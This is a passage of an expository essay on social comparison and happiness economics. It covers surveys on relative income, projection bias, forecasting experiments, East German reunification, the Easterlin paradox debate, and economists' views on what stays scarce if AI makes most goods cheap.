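The German answers are also hard to reconcile with the estimates of s from satisfaction surveys. Respondents could choose €3,000 a month where others have €2,000, or €4,000 where others have €6,000, the same proportions as in Frank's houses. Anyone with an s above 0.26 should have chosen the €3,000, and most estimates of s are higher than that. Yet two-thirds of respondents chose the €4,000 or had no preference. Perhaps a minority cares a great deal about relative income and pulls up the average, or perhaps people don't know or don't admit how much comparison affects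 them.

There is good evidence that people don't always admit to caring about relative income or about looking rich. In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (2025), Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 4,934 Americans. In the experiments about income, participants chose between situations that differed in their own income, the average income in the country and what other people believed they earned. Participants who answered for themselves preferred, on average, to be thought poorer than they were. Others guessed what most participants would choose, with a bonus for guessing right, and their answers showed the opposite preference. Their guesses implied that participants would give up 0.26% of their income to be thought 1% richer, and 0.16% to make the average income 1% lower.

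Bottan and three co-authors think people hide their vanity when they answer for themselves and reveal it when they guess about others. That is plausible, but people may also overestimate how vain others are. If the guesses are right, the researchers estimate that the desire to be richer than others is at most about a fifth as strong as the desire to look rich. In a version about school grades, participants wanted others to think well of their own grades but preferred a society in which other people's grades were higher.

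In an experiment, Obst told students what the extra money would be spent on. Relative income mattered most to them when the money was for clothes, food, education, health or private pensions. Neighbours can see clothes but can hardly see a pension, so the results don't support the view that the most visible goods are the most positional, as they should be if people want to look rich.

Even an honest respondent may not know how it would feel to live in either world. Tu and Hsee (2018), in *Hedonomics*, point out that people usually choose by comparing options side by side but then live with only one of them. Someone who reads the German question can see that €4,000 is more than €3,000. If he lived in the second world, he would no longer have the €3,000 option in front of him, but every day he would meet people who earn €6,000. Choices between worlds could therefore understate how much comparison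 would affect people living in them.

### Warm rooms and jewellery

A survey can avoid this difficulty by asking people about things they already have. In *Wealth, Warmth, and Well-Being*, Hsee, Yang and colleagues (2009) asked residents of 31 Chinese cities how happy they were with the temperature of their homes in winter and with their jewellery. Within a city, people with warmer rooms were happier with the temperature, and people with more valuable jewellery were happier with their jewellery. As with the lone worker's raise, either the absolute or the relative amount could explain this.

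Comparing whole cities distinguishes goods whose value depends on rank from goods whose value does not. Chicago Booth's *Looking for a Deal on Happiness?* reports that homes in Beijing averaged 18.6°C and residents' happiness with the temperature averaged 5.18, compared with 15°C and 4.6 in Nanjing. The average value of people's jewellery was 9,700 yuan in Shanghai and 4,300 in Wuhan, but their average happiness with it was almost the same, at 4.74 and 4.65. Across all 31 cities, people were happier with the temperature where homes were warmer, but no happier with their jewellery where it was worth more.

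The warmth result is close to a test of a shared gain. Beijing's homes are warmer because heating is standard there, so a resident's neighbours are just as warm as he is, and this doesn't seem to reduce his enjoyment of a warm room. The researchers' explanation is that people are born with a preference for warmth but learn to value jewellery from what others around them have.

Beijing and Nanjing differ in many other ways, and people's happiness with their room is only a small part of their happiness with their lives. People in Shanghai may also enjoy their jewellery more than people in Wuhan do, but rate it against a higher local standard. Still, the contrast suggests that using one comparison share for all of a person's income is too crude. The workers in the town should keep most of the benefit of their raise if they spend it on heating, but may keep almost none if they spend it on jewellery.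 Many purchases combine both kinds of benefit, as when a new house is warmer than the old one and larger than the neighbours'.

### What stays scarce if AI makes most things cheap

Advanced AI could make the material economy vastly more productive without increasing the number of hilltops. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where buyers pay partly for the involvement of a particular person. This sector includes art, handmade clothes, teaching, nursing and hospitality.

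Imas starts from farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% today, although Americans eat more than they did. Food became cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent the rest of their money on other things. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes cause more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices only about a quarter. If AI makes manufactured goods as cheap as food, people will again look for something else to buy. Imas thinks much of what they buy will be exclusive, because a desire to have what others lack is hard to satisfy.

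Two sets of experiments support the claim about exclusivity. In the first, which Imas ran with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that some other people, picked at random, would not be allowed to buy it. Participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off, and the exclusion was random, so it did not indicate that the product was good.

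In the second, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints whose descriptions varied in how much AI had contributed. People valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, but an AI-generated print only 21% more. Imas attributes the difference to a feeling that anything made with AI is reproducible, however few copies the seller promises to make.

Imas is mainly interested in jobs, but the experiments are less encouraging about satisfaction. If people pay double for something because others can't have it, the extra payment measures a pleasure that not everyone can enjoy at once, and those who go without may be less satisfied than if the product had never existed. An economy could keep growing by the usual measures through such purchases without making people more satisfied on average.

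But exclusivity explains only part of the relational sector. A patient values a nurse's attention whether or not the patient in the next bed gets the same. Such care is scarce in Hirsch's sense, because hours of human attention are limited. Hirsch borrowed the idea from the economist Roy Harrod, who pointed out that most people can never have a mansion that needs a large staff, however rich they become, because the staff would need such mansions too. We can learn little from experiments with art prints about how much people will pay for a human nurse when a machine can do the work.

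The strongest reply to Imas comes from Philip Trammell, another economist, in a comment on the essay. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and we are now hundreds of times richer than people were then, so by Imas's reasoning we should be spending a great deal on performers, but the share we spend is close to zero. Trammell thinks this is mostly because people kept inventing new things to buy that don't depend on a human touch, and that AI will speed up such inventions. Imas also points to the handmade clothes and human-made art that billionaires buy today, but Trammell answers that billionaires can only buy what already exists, so their spending is weak evidence of what everyone will buy once there are many new goods.

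Imas accepts that labour's share of total income may fall, so long as the relational sector remains a substantial part of the economy. In the United States, the sector already employs nearly 50 million people. The sector could still remain substantial if Trammell's objection is right, but the objection weakens the argument that exclusivity will guarantee this. The 21% premium on AI-generated prints also weakens that argument. It is smaller than the premium on human-made prints, but it shows that people will pay to be the only owner of something a machine made.

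People might also start competing for rank before any of this abundance arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI replaces all human labour on some uncertain future date, and the income from that labour then goes to households in proportion to the wealth they hold at the time. Each household therefore tries to save more than the others, but because they all do this, none gets ahead and they all consume less in the meantime. In the main version of the model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

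The model assumes a fixed amount of AI labour, which makes the competition fiercer than it would be if people could build more AI systems. But Frank's tax would not slow the race the model describes, because the tax exempts savings. In the model, giving every household the same share of the AI labour, regardless of wealth, does stop the race.

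## How people predict the effect of comparison, and where they go wrong

People who work longer hours for a bigger house, or save hard to get ahead of others, rely on a prediction of how satisfied the result will make them. Comparison can make that prediction too high or too low. A worker who learns that everyone in town will get a 50% raise has to guess how much of his pleasure will disappear because his neighbours are richer too, and that guess amounts to an expected comparison share.

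If k and the true s are both 0.5, the shared raise will bring him 0.10 points. He will expect 0.20 if he ignores comparison, and only 0.04 if he thinks comparison will cancel four-fifths of the gain. Researchers have found evidence of both mistakes, though rarely in the same kind of study.

### Imagining the future with today's standards

In *Income and Happiness*, Easterlin (2001) explained why people might overestimate how much happier a higher income will make them. Young adults start with fairly similar material aspirations whatever they earn, so those with higher incomes are happier. As people's incomes grow over their lives, their aspirations grow too, so they end up richer but no happier. When they look ahead, they imagine the higher income but keep their current aspirations, so they expect to become happier. When they look back, they apply their current aspirations to their past income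 and conclude that they were less happy than they really were.

A couple in a small flat, for example, may think how pleased they would be with a house and garden. They would be right if their standards stayed the same, but by the time they can afford the house, their friends may have houses too, and a garden will seem normal. Easterlin later argued that such mistakes lead people to spend too much time pursuing money and too little on their families and health.

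Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin put the general idea into a formula in 2003 and called it projection bias:

predicted value = (1 − a) × value under future standards + a × value under today's standards

At a = 0 the forecast is correct, and at a = 1 the forecaster assumes that his standards will never change.

For the shared raise, today's standard is what the neighbours earn now. Judged by that standard, the raise is worth k times the log rise in income, the same as a raise that only one worker gets. The future standard includes the neighbours' raises, so the true value is k(1 − s) times the log rise. Putting both values into the formula gives a forecast of k(1 − s + as) times the log rise, which is too high by a factor of 1 + as/(1 − s), or 1/(1 − s) when a is 1.

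| True s | Factor when a = 0.5 | Factor when a = 1 | Error in points when a = 1 (k = 0.5, 50% raise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.82 | 3.28 | 5.56 | 0.17 |

The factor grows without limit as s approaches 1, but only because the true gain shrinks toward zero. The error is never more than 0.20 points, which is what a lone worker would gain.

Projection bias also misleads people who get no raise. A worker left out of the town's raise will not foresee his loss of 0.10 points if he judges the future by today's standards. So the bias makes a broad plan to raise incomes look too good both to the people who gain and to those left out. When everyone's income is about to fall, the bias has the opposite effect, because people who forget that their neighbours will be poorer too expect to mind more than they will.

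The formula does not show why the forecaster keeps today's standards. He may forget that his neighbours will also get the raise, or remember it but underestimate how much he will care. He may also fail to foresee that he will get used to the money, which would disappoint him just as much if he alone got the raise. Evidence that people expect too much from money is therefore not enough to show that they overlook comparison.

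### How much people expect from money

People do seem to expect too much of a higher income. *Buying well-being* (Aknin, Wiwad and Hanniball, 2018) describes two studies that compared beliefs about income with the facts. In the first, by Kahneman and four colleagues (2006), working women guessed how much time people with different incomes spend in a bad mood. They were right that people with incomes above $100,000 a year spend less time in a bad mood than people with incomes below $20,000, but they greatly exaggerated the difference.

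In the second, Aknin, Norton and Dunn (2009) asked people to report their own income and happiness and to predict how happy people at various other incomes were. Participants thought the poor were quite miserable and the rich very happy. Richer participants were happier, but by much less than people predicted. The review also cites a 2010 paper by Cone and Gilovich for a different view.

These studies asked about rich and poor people living at the same time, and the gap in satisfaction between them already includes whatever the rich gain from being ahead. Participants overestimated that gap, so they overestimated k in the satisfaction formula. Someone can overestimate k and also ignore comparison. A worker who believes k is 0.75 when it is really 0.5, and who also ignores a comparison share of 0.5, will expect 0.30 points from the shared raise and get 0.10.

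It is also unclear why the women in the first study made exaggerated guesses. A woman with a comfortable income may have shown projection bias, judging life on $20,000 by her own standards, which someone used to living on $20,000 would not share. Or she may have imagined that poor people spend much of the day thinking about what others have, and so expected too much comparison.

Researchers can learn more by asking people to predict their own futures and later checking the predictions. Odermatt and Stutzer (2017), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, did this with a German panel survey. Every year from 1991 to 2004, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how satisfied they were with their lives and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. For people who had just been through a major event, the researchers compared the effect these people expected it to have on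 their satisfaction in five years with its effect five years later. They measured both against the same person's answers from more than three years before the event.

| Event | Effect in the first year | Effect expected in five years | Effect after five years | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a spouse | −1.24 | −0.62 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | 0.33 |
| Unemployment after a plant closure | −1.08 | −0.63 | −0.14 | 0.52 |
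| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | 0.56 |
| Marriage | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.48 |

People who had lost a spouse expected to recover about half of their lost satisfaction over five years, but on average they recovered all of it, so they failed to foresee about half of the change. The evidence is weaker for disability and marriage, where the errors are only marginally significant, and the study found no reliable error after separation or divorce. Plant closures are a useful check, because gloominess is unlikely to be the reason workers lose their jobs when a whole plant shuts.

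Odermatt and Stutzer's a covers more than the a in the original formula. A widow may be too pessimistic because she doesn't foresee getting used to living alone, or because she doesn't foresee a new partner. People who remained widowed or disabled for the full five years made errors of about the same size, so unforeseen adaptation is probably at least part of the explanation.

None of these events was a rise in income, and the study did not measure comparison. If people failed to foresee half of the effect of comparison, much as they failed to foresee their adaptation, they would overestimate the benefit of a shared raise by 50% when s is 0.5. But there is no strong reason to expect people to miss the same fraction of both effects. Most people can remember envying someone, whereas adaptation is easy to miss because it means no longer noticing something.

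### Optimism around the world

Easterlin's evidence for projected aspirations came from Cantril's surveys in the 1960s, in which people in nearly every country placed their future higher on the ladder than their present, and their past lower. Later surveys have repeated the result on a much larger scale. Deaton (2017), in *What do self-reports of wellbeing say about life-cycle theory and policy?*, analysed more than 1.7 million Gallup interviews from 166 countries. Interviewers asked people for their present step on the ladder, then where they thought they would stand in about five years.

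Young people expected their ladder scores to rise a lot. The expected gain was smaller at older ages, and in rich countries people over about 65 expected their scores to fall. Since average ladder scores differ little between age groups, Deaton concludes that most of these hopes cannot have come true. Gallup did not follow the same people over time, so unexpected disasters in every country, year after year, could in principle explain the unmet expectations, but he finds this hard to believe.

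Other studies have checked the forecasts more directly. Busseri (2022), in *The Global Belief That "Life Gets Better and Better"*, compared forecasts with later changes in national averages in 137 countries and found that people had expected too much, especially in less prosperous and less well-functioning countries. *Forecasting life satisfaction across adulthood* (2013), which followed individual Germans for five years at a time, found that younger adults overestimated their future satisfaction and older adults generally underestimated theirs.

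Projection bias could explain the errors of both young and old people. A young person who expects to earn more and an old person who expects worse health would each overestimate the effect of the change if they judged it by their current standards. But Deaton suggests a simpler explanation for the optimism, that people may be reporting what they hope for. People could give the same answers out of hope even if they never compared themselves with anyone, so these surveys are weak evidence of whether people foresee comparison.

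### Expecting to compare more than one does

The evidence for the opposite mistake comes from five experiments at Harvard, reported in *Consuming experience* (Morewedge, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010). Some students ate potato crisps and rated how much they enjoyed them, while others only imagined eating them and predicted their enjoyment. Each student also encountered another food that was either better than the crisps, usually chocolate, or worse, usually tinned sardines. The students marked their answers on a 143-millimetre line from "not at all" to "very much".

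In the first experiment, with 45 students, the other food came before the crisps. Forecasters rated their expected enjoyment of the crisps at 74.6 after chocolate and 115.4 after sardines. The students who ate the crisps rated their enjoyment at 96.9 and 94.4, so the other food made no real difference to how much they enjoyed them.

| Experiment | Forecast, better food | Forecast, worse food | Eaten, better food | Eaten, worse food |
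|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Other food first | 74.6 | 115.4 | 96.9 | 94.4 |
| 2. Other food afterwards | 48.8 | 101.8 | 102.3 | 114.0 |
| 3. Other foods in a corner of the room | 56.2 | 90.2 | 82.2 | 72.2 |
| 4. Chocolate or sardines first | 62.9 | 89.7 | 94.9 | 92.8 |
| 4. Better or worse crisps first | 83.2 | 86.4 | 74.9 | 98.8 |
| 5. One crisp every 15 seconds | 72.0 | 109.2 | 99.8 | 88.5 |
| 5. One crisp every 45 seconds | 78.7 | 104.6 | 75.3 | 107.6 |

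The second and third experiments addressed possible objections. Forecasters in the first experiment might have misjudged how the taste of chocolate or sardines would mix with that of crisps, so in the second the crisps came first. In the third, the other foods sat in a corner and nobody tasted, rated or mentioned them. Forecasters still expected the other foods to matter, but they again had no significant effect on eaters.

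Morewedge and four co-authors attribute the results to attention. A person comparing two things has to keep both in mind and work out how they are alike before noticing how they differ. Eating takes up much of the attention this requires, but imagining a crisp takes up little. Forecasters overlook this difference, so they expect to think about the chocolate while eating the crisps.

The last experiment tested this explanation by freeing the eaters' attention. Students normally ate about one crisp every 15 seconds. When a bell slowed them to one every 45 seconds, they enjoyed the crisps much less with chocolate on the table than with sardines, as the forecasters had predicted. The forecasters gave similar answers at both speeds.

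The fourth experiment is less often mentioned in arguments about income but may be more relevant to them. When the other food was a better or worse brand of crisps, the eaters easily compared the two, and their enjoyment differed by about 24 points. The forecasters expected almost no difference, so they underestimated how much people compare similar things. Clark and Senik found that people mostly compare their pay with that of colleagues, which is much more like comparing two brands of crisps than comparing crisps with chocolate.

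The five experiments were small, with roughly 8 to 15 students in each group. In all five, the probability of getting the key result by chance was between 0.026 and 0.05, close to the usual limit of 0.05. Five real effects would normally give a wider spread of values, including some much smaller ones, so the true effects may be weaker than those in the table. But an earlier jellybean study by Novemsky and Ratner supports the basic finding, because its participants also overestimated how much a better or worse flavour would affect their enjoyment of the next one.

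Morewedge and colleagues warn that food may be a special case, because eating may take up more attention than being satisfied with one's income or home. They expect the same principles to apply to income and homes, but leave that question to future research. A salary does not occupy the senses, so people can think about other people's salaries whenever they have a quiet moment, which makes them more like the slow eaters than the fast ones.

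### The forecaster's attention

Focalism may cause both mistakes. It can make a person who imagines his own raise overlook his neighbours' raises. A student who imagines eating crisps next to a bar of chocolate can see the chocolate and expects to keep thinking about it. If this is right, the same worker might expect too much if he hears that he will get a raise, and too little if he hears that he and all his neighbours will.

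People expect comparison to matter when a question draws attention to it. Morewedge and colleagues give the example of choosing between a job that pays $45,000 where everyone else gets $40,000, and one that pays $50,000 where everyone else gets $55,000. Even people who choose the second job typically predict they would have been happier with the first.

But that prediction may not be a mistake. According to the formula for satisfaction, anyone with an s above 0.33 would be more satisfied in the lower-paid job, and five of the six estimates of s collected earlier are above that. The crisps study can't show whether people overestimate the effect of comparing incomes. To find out, researchers would have to follow people into both kinds of job and ask them how they felt.

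The way researchers ask for forecasts can also produce errors. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) asked students before the 2008 American election how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. Some predicted how they would feel in general, and others how they would feel about the result. Students accurately predicted their feelings about the result. They overestimated their reaction only when they had predicted their feelings in general and later reported them without any mention of the election.

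In a follow-up, Levine and colleagues found that most people misread the general question as asking how they would feel while thinking about the event. Making the question clearer reduced the error. A resident of the town may correctly predict how he will feel whenever he notices his neighbour's new car. Researchers who took his answer as a forecast of his mood all day would wrongly conclude that he had overestimated the effect of comparison. Such a misreading cannot easily explain the crisps result, since forecasters and eaters both rated the crisps rather than their general mood. Odermatt and Stutzer also largely avoided the problem, because the German survey's question about life in five years did not mention a particular event.

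### Judging a life and living it

The conflicting evidence may also reflect what researchers measured. Easterlin's argument concerns overall happiness, and Odermatt and Stutzer used life evaluations, while Morewedge and colleagues measured momentary enjoyment. Someone rating his life from 0 to 10 has to stop and think, and comparing himself with other people is an obvious way to choose a number. He has less attention to spare for his neighbours' incomes while driving to work or putting the children to bed.

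The comparison share could therefore be larger for life evaluation than for momentary feeling. Suppose it is 0.5 for life evaluation and 0.1 for mood, and a worker expects 0.3 for both (these figures are invented). He will expect to keep 70% of the benefit of his raise if the whole town gets the same raise. He will actually keep 50% of the improvement in his life evaluation and 90% of the improvement in his mood. The same belief will have led him to expect too little comparison for life evaluation and too much for mood.

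Some evidence fits this account. The women in Kahneman's study exaggerated the connection between income and bad moods, and in a Kenyan trial of cash transfers, neighbours' gains lowered people's life satisfaction without clearly affecting their mood. The experiment by Ifcher and colleagues fits less well, because participants' mood fell as soon as they learned that a partner had received more money. But the attention account can explain this too, since they had only just learned about the partner and had little else to think about.

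The account is plausible but has not yet been tested directly. A direct test would have people forecast their life evaluation and daily mood before their reference group got richer, and then have the same people report both afterwards.

### What East Germans expected from reunification

No known study has compared forecasts of a society-wide change with later reports in a way that isolates the effect of comparison. But *How Well Do Individuals Predict Their Future Life Satisfaction?* (Frijters, Haisken-DeNew and Shields, 2003) does compare such forecasts with what followed. It uses the German panel survey to follow 2,725 East Germans after reunification in 1990, which hardly anyone had expected.

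In 1991, East Germans expected their average life satisfaction to be 7.31 in 1996, but that year they reported 6.38. Their forecasts from 1992 were 0.64 points too high, those from 1993 were 0.33 too high, and those from 1994 were almost exactly right. West Germans made a smaller error of 0.29 points in 1991, which had disappeared by 1993.

East Germans correctly predicted that they would become more satisfied after reunification. The satisfaction they expected for 1996 was about what West Germans reported in 1991. Perhaps they assumed that once they lived like West Germans, they would feel like them. If they also began to compare themselves with West Germans, who were still richer, they would have been disappointed in the way projection bias predicts.

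Two details fit this explanation. Among otherwise similar people, those who moved to the West overestimated their satisfaction in 1996 by 1.35 points more than those who stayed, and people who lived near the old border overestimated it by 0.29 points more than those who lived farther away. Both groups probably had more contact with West Germans than other East Germans did. But movers may also have had higher hopes or more trouble settling in, and the study included no question about whom people compared themselves with.

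Most of the predictable error was common to the whole population. The average overestimate accounted for about a fifth of the total squared error in the 1991 forecasts, while all the measured personal characteristics together accounted for about 2%. This shared error could come from a shared misunderstanding of comparison, but it could equally have arisen because jobs and wages turned out worse than people had good reason to expect in 1991. In that case, their forecasts would have been too high even if they had understood comparison perfectly. Frijters and colleagues accept that their data cannot distinguish a mistaken forecast from an unexpected economy-wide shock.

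They also used the survey to check Easterlin's claim that people typically expect to be happier in the future. From 1991 to 1999, 44% of East Germans expected to be more satisfied in five years, 35% expected no change, and 21% expected to be less satisfied. Even in 1991, more than a quarter expected no improvement. This is evidence against projected aspirations being universal, though the average forecast can be too high even if some people are not optimistic.

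The researchers think East Germans learned from experience, since individuals' forecasts also came to match their own later answers more closely. Some of the accuracy of the 1994 forecasts may have been luck. 1994 was a recession year and 1999 was a boom year, so satisfaction in 1999 may have been higher than people could reasonably have predicted. The researchers tentatively conclude that people forecast their satisfaction fairly well in normal times and poorly during a great transition. East Germans took about four years in the new society to correct their forecasts, and people judging such a change in advance don't have that experience.

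## The Easterlin paradox: does long-run growth raise national happiness?

East Germans became more satisfied after reunification, but by much less than they had expected. Economists have data on slower changes of this kind in many other countries, and have argued for fifty years about whether economic growth makes nations happier. If social comparison cancels most of the benefit of a shared gain, growth should do little for happiness.

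The Easterlin paradox is that richer countries are happier at any one time, but over decades, countries whose economies grow faster do not become happier faster. Happiness here means life evaluation. The paradox is compatible with a country's happiness rising and falling with its economy over a few years. It is also compatible with happiness rising over the long run, as it did in most of the countries Easterlin studied.

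When Easterlin described the paradox in 1974, the only long series of happiness data came from the United States. American happiness rose from 1946 until about 1957 and had fallen back by 1970. In *Paradox Lost?*, Easterlin (2016) added four more decades of data. Real income per person had more than tripled since 1946, while happiness was flat or had perhaps declined. He had added other rich countries in 1995 and poorer ones in 2010, when he and his colleagues also clarified that the claim concerned only long-run trends.

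Critics see this last step as a retreat. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven argue in *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations Between 1946-2019* that Easterlin first held that rich and poor nations were equally happy, then that growth did not raise happiness, and finally that growth did not raise it in the long run. O'Connor replies that Easterlin was already looking for a lasting trend in 1974, and that the definition became more exact as data accumulated.

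### How comparison could produce both halves

Suppose everyone compares their income with the national average. In any one survey, that average is the same for everybody, so by the comparison formula a person who earns twice as much as another is more satisfied by k × ln 2 (0.35 points when k is 0.5), whatever the value of s. When growth doubles all incomes, the average doubles too, and people gain only 0.17 points at s = 0.5 and nothing at s = 1. Easterlin and O'Connor give the example of a lottery, where a winner becomes happier but nobody would if everyone won. By the formula, nobody would gain only if s is 1, which is higher than any of the six estimates collected earlier.

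Adaptation alone cannot explain both halves of the paradox. If people got used to whatever they earned, the rich would end up no happier than the poor. To stay happier, the rich would need new raises more often than the poor, and inequality would have to keep growing.

Social comparison explains differences in happiness between countries less well than differences within them. If people compare themselves with their compatriots, they should be about equally satisfied in rich and poor countries, but people in rich countries are more satisfied. *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?*, by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, raises this objection. O'Connor answers with Easterlin's "head start" hypothesis. The countries of north-western Europe that industrialised first also had strong institutions and good education, and they were the first to protect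 workers and provide social insurance. On this view, these policies made people happier, and countries did not have to be rich to adopt them. Germany introduced social insurance in the 1880s, when its income per person was below $4,000 in 2011 prices. But if the hypothesis is right, comparison explains only the differences within countries, and the differences between them need a separate, historical explanation.

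Recessions are also hard for the theory to explain. Because everyone's income falls together, comparison with others should make the loss hurt less, yet American happiness fell to its lowest recorded level in the recession of 2007–2009. Easterlin and O'Connor suggest that in a recession people compare their income with their own previous peak instead of with other people's incomes. They still have to pay the debts they took on in better times, and people feel losses more strongly than gains. A shared loss may then hurt about as much as a private one, even if a shared gain pleases less than a private gain. The comparison formula treats gains and losses alike, so a reviewer who used it to assess a plan that lowered everyone's income would probably underestimate the harm.

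### Testing the long-run claim

To test the paradox, researchers fit a straight line to each country's average happiness scores over time, which gives the change in points per year. They then calculate the average annual growth of real income per person over the same years and check whether happiness rose faster in countries where income grew faster.

The table shows the first two steps for six countries, from a 2020 working paper by Easterlin and O'Connor. The data come from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which measure life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10.

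| Country | Period | Income growth per year | Change in satisfaction per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1981–2018 | 0.9% | +0.018 |
| United States | 1981–2017 | 1.8% | −0.013 |
| Spain | 1981–2017 | 2.9% | +0.019 |
| South Korea | 1982–2018 | 5.7% | +0.027 |
| Nigeria | 1990–2018 | 6.0% | −0.035 |
| China | 1990–2018 | 6.2% | +0.004 |

Mexico grew most slowly but gained about as much satisfaction as Spain, while Nigeria grew almost as fast as China and became less satisfied.

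Each series has to cover at least one full cycle of boom and recession. Suppose a country's happiness falls from 7 to 6.5 in a recession and returns to 7 over the next eight years. A series that starts in the worst year will show happiness rising by half a point while the economy grows strongly, but one that starts two years earlier will show no rise. Easterlin and O'Connor therefore require at least 12 years of data. When they accepted 10-year series from the Gallup World Poll, the estimated effect of growth more than doubled and became marginally significant.

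They also cite Bartolini and Sarracino, who found that the relationship weakened over longer periods and was no longer significant over 15 years or more. This supports the paradox, but it also weakens some of the evidence for it, because the Gallup series cover only 12 to 15 years. A table in the 2020 paper labels the Gallup results "medium-run".

Countries leaving communism are an extreme case of the same problem. Their economies collapsed around 1990, and people lost guaranteed jobs, health care and childcare. In 13 of these countries, including Slovenia and Ukraine, the satisfaction surveys began near the bottom of the slump or later, so they recorded only the recovery. Income in the 13 countries grew by an average of 5.1% a year, and satisfaction rose by 0.09 points a year. In developed countries, income grew by 2.3% a year and satisfaction barely rose. Including the 13 countries in the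 analysis therefore makes growth appear to raise happiness. Yet among the 13, satisfaction did not rise faster where the economy grew faster. Easterlin and O'Connor conclude that people in these countries were recovering from a social collapse, and that growth did not speed the recovery.

### How large is the effect?

The test estimates a slope, the extra points of happiness per year associated with each extra percentage point of annual growth. The next table uses each slope to show how many years an extra percentage point of growth would take to raise happiness by one point, and how much happiness would rise if income doubled. All figures are approximate.

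| Data | Slope | Years to add one point | Points per doubling of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values surveys, 54 countries, without the 13 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Values surveys, all 67 countries | 0.005 | 200 | 0.4 |
| Gallup, 96 countries, without those that left communism | 0.002 | 500 | 0.2 |
| Gallup, all 123 countries | 0.006 | 170 | 0.4 |
| Gallup, only countries that left communism | 0.010 | 100 | 0.7 |
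| Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven, 118 series | 0.0035 | 290 | 0.2 |

O'Connor stresses that even with the largest slope he and Easterlin estimated, a country would need an extra percentage point of annual growth for about 100 years to raise happiness by one point. Beja (2014), in *Income growth and happiness*, also found a positive but very small long-run effect, and argued that critics of the paradox must show an effect that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice.

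An extra percentage point of annual growth is a small change, which is partly why it would take 100 years to raise happiness by one point at a slope of 0.010. Over that time, it would make a country about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. According to Founders Pledge, a country that is twice as rich as another is typically about 0.5 points happier, which would predict a gain of about 0.7 points here. If the 0.010 slope were correct, growth would raise happiness by more than the gap between rich and poor countries suggests, and there would be no paradox. The evidence for the paradox is therefore the smaller slopes of 0.001 and 0.002. The fact that one point would take 100 years is relevant to a separate question, whether governments should prioritize growth.

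### The critics and Easterlin's replies

The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that the paradox rested on Easterlin's failure to find a statistically significant relationship between economic growth and happiness. In a later paper with Daniel Sacks, they used the World Values Survey and the Eurobarometer, a survey of European countries, to argue that happiness rises with national income. Easterlin and O'Connor reply that the three left out the fifth round of the World Values Survey, which had been available for four years, and cut the Eurobarometer series into ten-year segments, although some lasted 30 years. Most of the remaining series covered about a decade and mainly reflected booms and recessions.

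Easterlin also repeated the test with 43 countries and found a slope of 0.00097, which was far from significant. The slope remained insignificant when he used the critics' method of comparing total changes between the first and last surveys, and when he left out five countries whose samples Stevenson and Wolfers had considered unrepresentative.

These replies do not settle the matter, because the true slope may not be zero even if the estimate is not significantly different from zero. Based on the standard errors in the 2020 paper, the gain from a doubling of income could plausibly be between −0.2 and 0.3 points in the values surveys and between −0.2 and 0.6 points in the Gallup data. The Gallup range includes both no gain and the 0.5 points expected from the gap between countries. The values surveys are harder to reconcile with a gain of 0.5 points, but they allow one well above zero.

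Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, who had largely sided with Easterlin, accepted this point in a discussion of the Founders Pledge analysis and credited it to the researcher Caspar Kaiser. Plant compared the problem to detecting climate change with only 100 years of data, and concluded that we probably don't have enough data to know whether the paradox is true.

The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven has argued against Easterlin since 1991. For their recent paper, Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven used only series with at least ten surveys over at least 20 years, stricter requirements than Easterlin's. Happiness rose in 67 of the series and fell in 25. O'Connor objects to counts of this kind. The economy grew in every one of these countries, so the count doesn't show that growth was the reason happiness rose more often than it fell.

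Their better evidence is that happiness tended to rise more where growth was faster, with a correlation of 0.28. They criticise Easterlin and O'Connor for leaving out formerly communist countries, which they regard as a natural experiment in rapid growth. But the correlation falls to 0.18 without Hungary, Poland and Romania. They also count several series from the same country separately, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

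With the slope of 0.0035 that Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven report, a country growing at a typical 2.2% a year would take about 130 years to gain one point of happiness, not the 25 years they state. They announce the "demise" of the paradox in their subtitle, but their estimate lies within the range that Easterlin and O'Connor had already published.

### One country or one year

Founders Pledge used Easterlin and O'Connor's preferred slopes to calculate that doubling income would add 0.07 points in the values surveys and 0.17 in Gallup. Two small changes to the Gallup analysis each raised the figure to 0.3 points, which is closer to the 0.5 predicted from the gap between countries than to zero.

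The first change was to leave out India. Easterlin and O'Connor had left China out of this analysis as a country moving away from socialism, and Founders Pledge argued that India had made a similar gradual transition. India's income grew by 6.9% a year while its ladder score fell by 0.11 points a year, so leaving it out is bound to make growth look better for happiness and may seem convenient. Leaving out China is also hard to justify. Such countries were excluded because their surveys recorded only the recovery from a collapse, but China's economy grew rapidly in the 1990s.

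The second change was to use happiness data up to 2020 instead of 2019. Most economies shrank in 2020 because of the pandemic, so by Easterlin's reasoning 2020 is a bad year to end a series. Neither change is clearly an improvement, but a result that depends on one country or one year is not very secure.

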